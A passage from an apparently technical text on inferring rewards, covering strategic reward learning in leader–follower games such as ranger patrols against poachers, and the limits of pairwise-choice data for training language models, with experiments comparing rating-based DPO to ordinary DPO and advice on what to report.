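An observer may want to infer rewards to predict how someone will react to the observer's own actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it. One of its applications is wildlife protection, where rangers plan patrols and poachers decide where to hunt.

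The leader does not need to recover the follower's true rewards. The inferred rewards only need to predict the follower's best responses well enough for the leader to choose a nearly optimal strategy, a condition called "strategic identifiability". This condition allows a good deal of ambiguity in the rewards. Because the poachers (the follower) choose by the logit rule, the rangers (the leader) do not need to know the level or the unit of the poachers' rewards.

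The rangers do need to know how the poachers would respond to patrols they have not tried yet. Suppose the rangers divide their time equally between two sites, and poachers visit both sites equally often. The poachers may value an unguarded site at 1 and a guarded one at 0, or they may ignore patrols and value every site at 0.5. Each site is worth 0.5 on average in both cases, so the poachers behave identically however long the rangers watch. If the rangers then move all patrols to the first site, and the noise scale is 1, the share of poachers choosing the second site rises to 73% if they prefer unguarded sites but stays at 50% if they ignore patrols.

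Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no single strategy gives the leader enough information, even with unlimited observations. They therefore have the leader vary its strategy, choosing the variations that reveal most about the follower. With K observations, the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many observations. The guarantee assumes that the follower's rewards are a weighted sum of known features.

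### Training language models on pairwise choices

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. A common method fits logit scores to the choices and then trains the model to give answers with high scores. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that these choices are the wrong kind of data because they do not show how much each improvement matters.

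In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B makes small improvements to spelling and style on two others. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, model A is far better. If the correction were worth only 0.1, model B would be better, and the results of the three comparisons would be the same. Multiplying the values on each prompt by a different positive number can therefore change which model is better without changing the data, so the choice between the models fails the transformation test.

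Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model if it sees only which answer is better on each prompt. They consider two models, one better on the first prompt and the other on the second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. The algorithm receives identical data from both developers, so it picks the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

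The problem arises only if improving one answer means giving up an improvement elsewhere. In one training run, the training error on 27 of 100 test examples was higher at the end than at the start. Training therefore made some answers worse by this measure, but this alone does not show that different data would have led to better trade-offs.

The theorem covers only ordinal comparisons within a prompt. The developer could also ask people whether they would rather have the medical error corrected or both small improvements made. The answer would still be ordinal, but it would settle the choice between the two models. Choices between gambles could also show how much each improvement matters. Numerical ratings are therefore not the only way to compare improvements across prompts.

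### What choice frequencies can add

The proof also assumes that people always pick the better answer, but their choices are noisy. One could reply that a fitted logit model uses this noise to measure magnitudes. If people choose one improvement 73% of the time and another 95% of the time, the model estimates that the second is about three times as large.

Whitfill and Slocum respond that choice frequencies can misrepresent how important an improvement is. Almost everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over the same answer with one, and almost everyone will choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so the logit model assigns about the same size to both improvements.

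Xing studied this problem of unequal noise scales. If both frequencies are 99.9%, both log odds are 6.9. That fits a spelling correction worth 0.2 with a noise scale of 0.03, and a medical correction worth 100 with a noise scale of 14.5. People never choose between answers to different prompts, so nothing in the data connects the two scales. Frequencies this close to 100% are also hard to measure precisely.

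Whitfill and Slocum also object that most datasets contain only one choice for each pair of answers, so there is no frequency to measure. This objection is weaker, because a fitted model can combine data from similar pairs. With thousands of comparisons that involve spelling errors, it can estimate how often people choose the correctly spelled answer. But the estimate doesn't show whether they choose it because spelling matters or because the error is easy to see.

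The reply therefore works if the noise scale is the same for all prompts, the frequencies are moderate, and the people making the choices have similar values. These conditions may roughly hold when all the improvements are of one kind, such as more or less detail in a summary. They are much less plausible when some improvements concern spelling errors and others concern medical advice.

### Ratings and experiments

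To measure magnitudes directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people to state the most they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected over 25,000 ratings, and the raters reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. The payments were hypothetical. For some ratings, people compared each improvement with a reference improvement instead of naming a sum. On a small separate set of answers, agreement between raters was about 67%.

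The logit model assumes logistic noise within each comparison. It does not specify how true differences in value vary from one pair of answers to another. The fact that the ratings are more concentrated around the centre than a logistic distribution is therefore not evidence against the model, although the researchers treat it as such.

A model trained on the ratings predicted new ratings with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The ratings therefore contain consistent information, although a model trained to predict ratings has an obvious advantage in this test.

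The first main experiment is more convincing because it checks the ratings against people's own trade-offs. Two models differed on only three prompts. Raters judged the answers to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers compared a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that uses the ratings with ordinary DPO, which trains a model on the choices without first fitting separate scores.

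In 401 cases, the version with ratings favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because either model counted as correct when the rater was indifferent. The results may somewhat overstate the advantage, because the researchers tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that gave promising results.

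In the second experiment, an existing scoring model supplied the "true" value of each answer. Training on the exact differences in value led to an average score 50% higher than training only on which answer was better. This test favours ratings because the differences contained no errors and the simulated choices contained no noise. Without noise, repeating a choice could not have revealed how large a difference was.

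The third experiment used the human ratings to train a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Measure | Choices only | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by the ratings | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by importance as judged by another language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred answer, differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
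| Preferred answer, differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on the ratings barely changed how often the model got the preferred answer overall, but the model did better on the important cases and worse on style, as one would expect if the ratings helped it set priorities. Whitfill and Slocum describe the last row as about 55% more wins, but the difference is only 2.1 percentage points. They give no standard errors for these results, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on how far training may move the model from its starting point. With a looser limit, the second row became 47.2% against 75.6%. With a tighter limit, it was 22.8% against 28.2%.

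### What to report

Anyone who reports inferred preferences should give readers enough information to repeat the transformation test for their own decisions. The table gives these details for two cases from this section.

| What to state | UCB learner with an unknown bonus | Choices between answers to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Final pull counts from one run of 10,000 rounds | Usually one choice per pair of answers, pooled over people |
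| Learning rule or noise law | UCB, with the same bonus formula for every arm | Logit, with the same noise scale for every prompt |
| Source of the unit | None | None, because the scores are relative to the noise |
| Remaining ambiguity | A common factor for the gaps and a common constant for the rewards | A separate constant for each prompt and a common factor, or a separate factor for each prompt if noise scales differ |
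| Result under a rival assumption | Under successive elimination, C's gap is 2.2 times B's instead of 2.5 | With a larger noise scale on medical prompts, model A may be better than model B |

The rival assumption should be one that a critic would find plausible, because assuming the wrong learning rule can do harm, as Chan and colleagues found when they paired robots with learners the robots were not trained for. The report should also state whether the decision changes, not just whether the estimates do. For example, B is 60% of the way from C to A under UCB and 55% under successive elimination. Ignoring sampling error, B is better than an even gamble between A and C under both rules, but it is better than a gamble with a 58% chance of A only under UCB.
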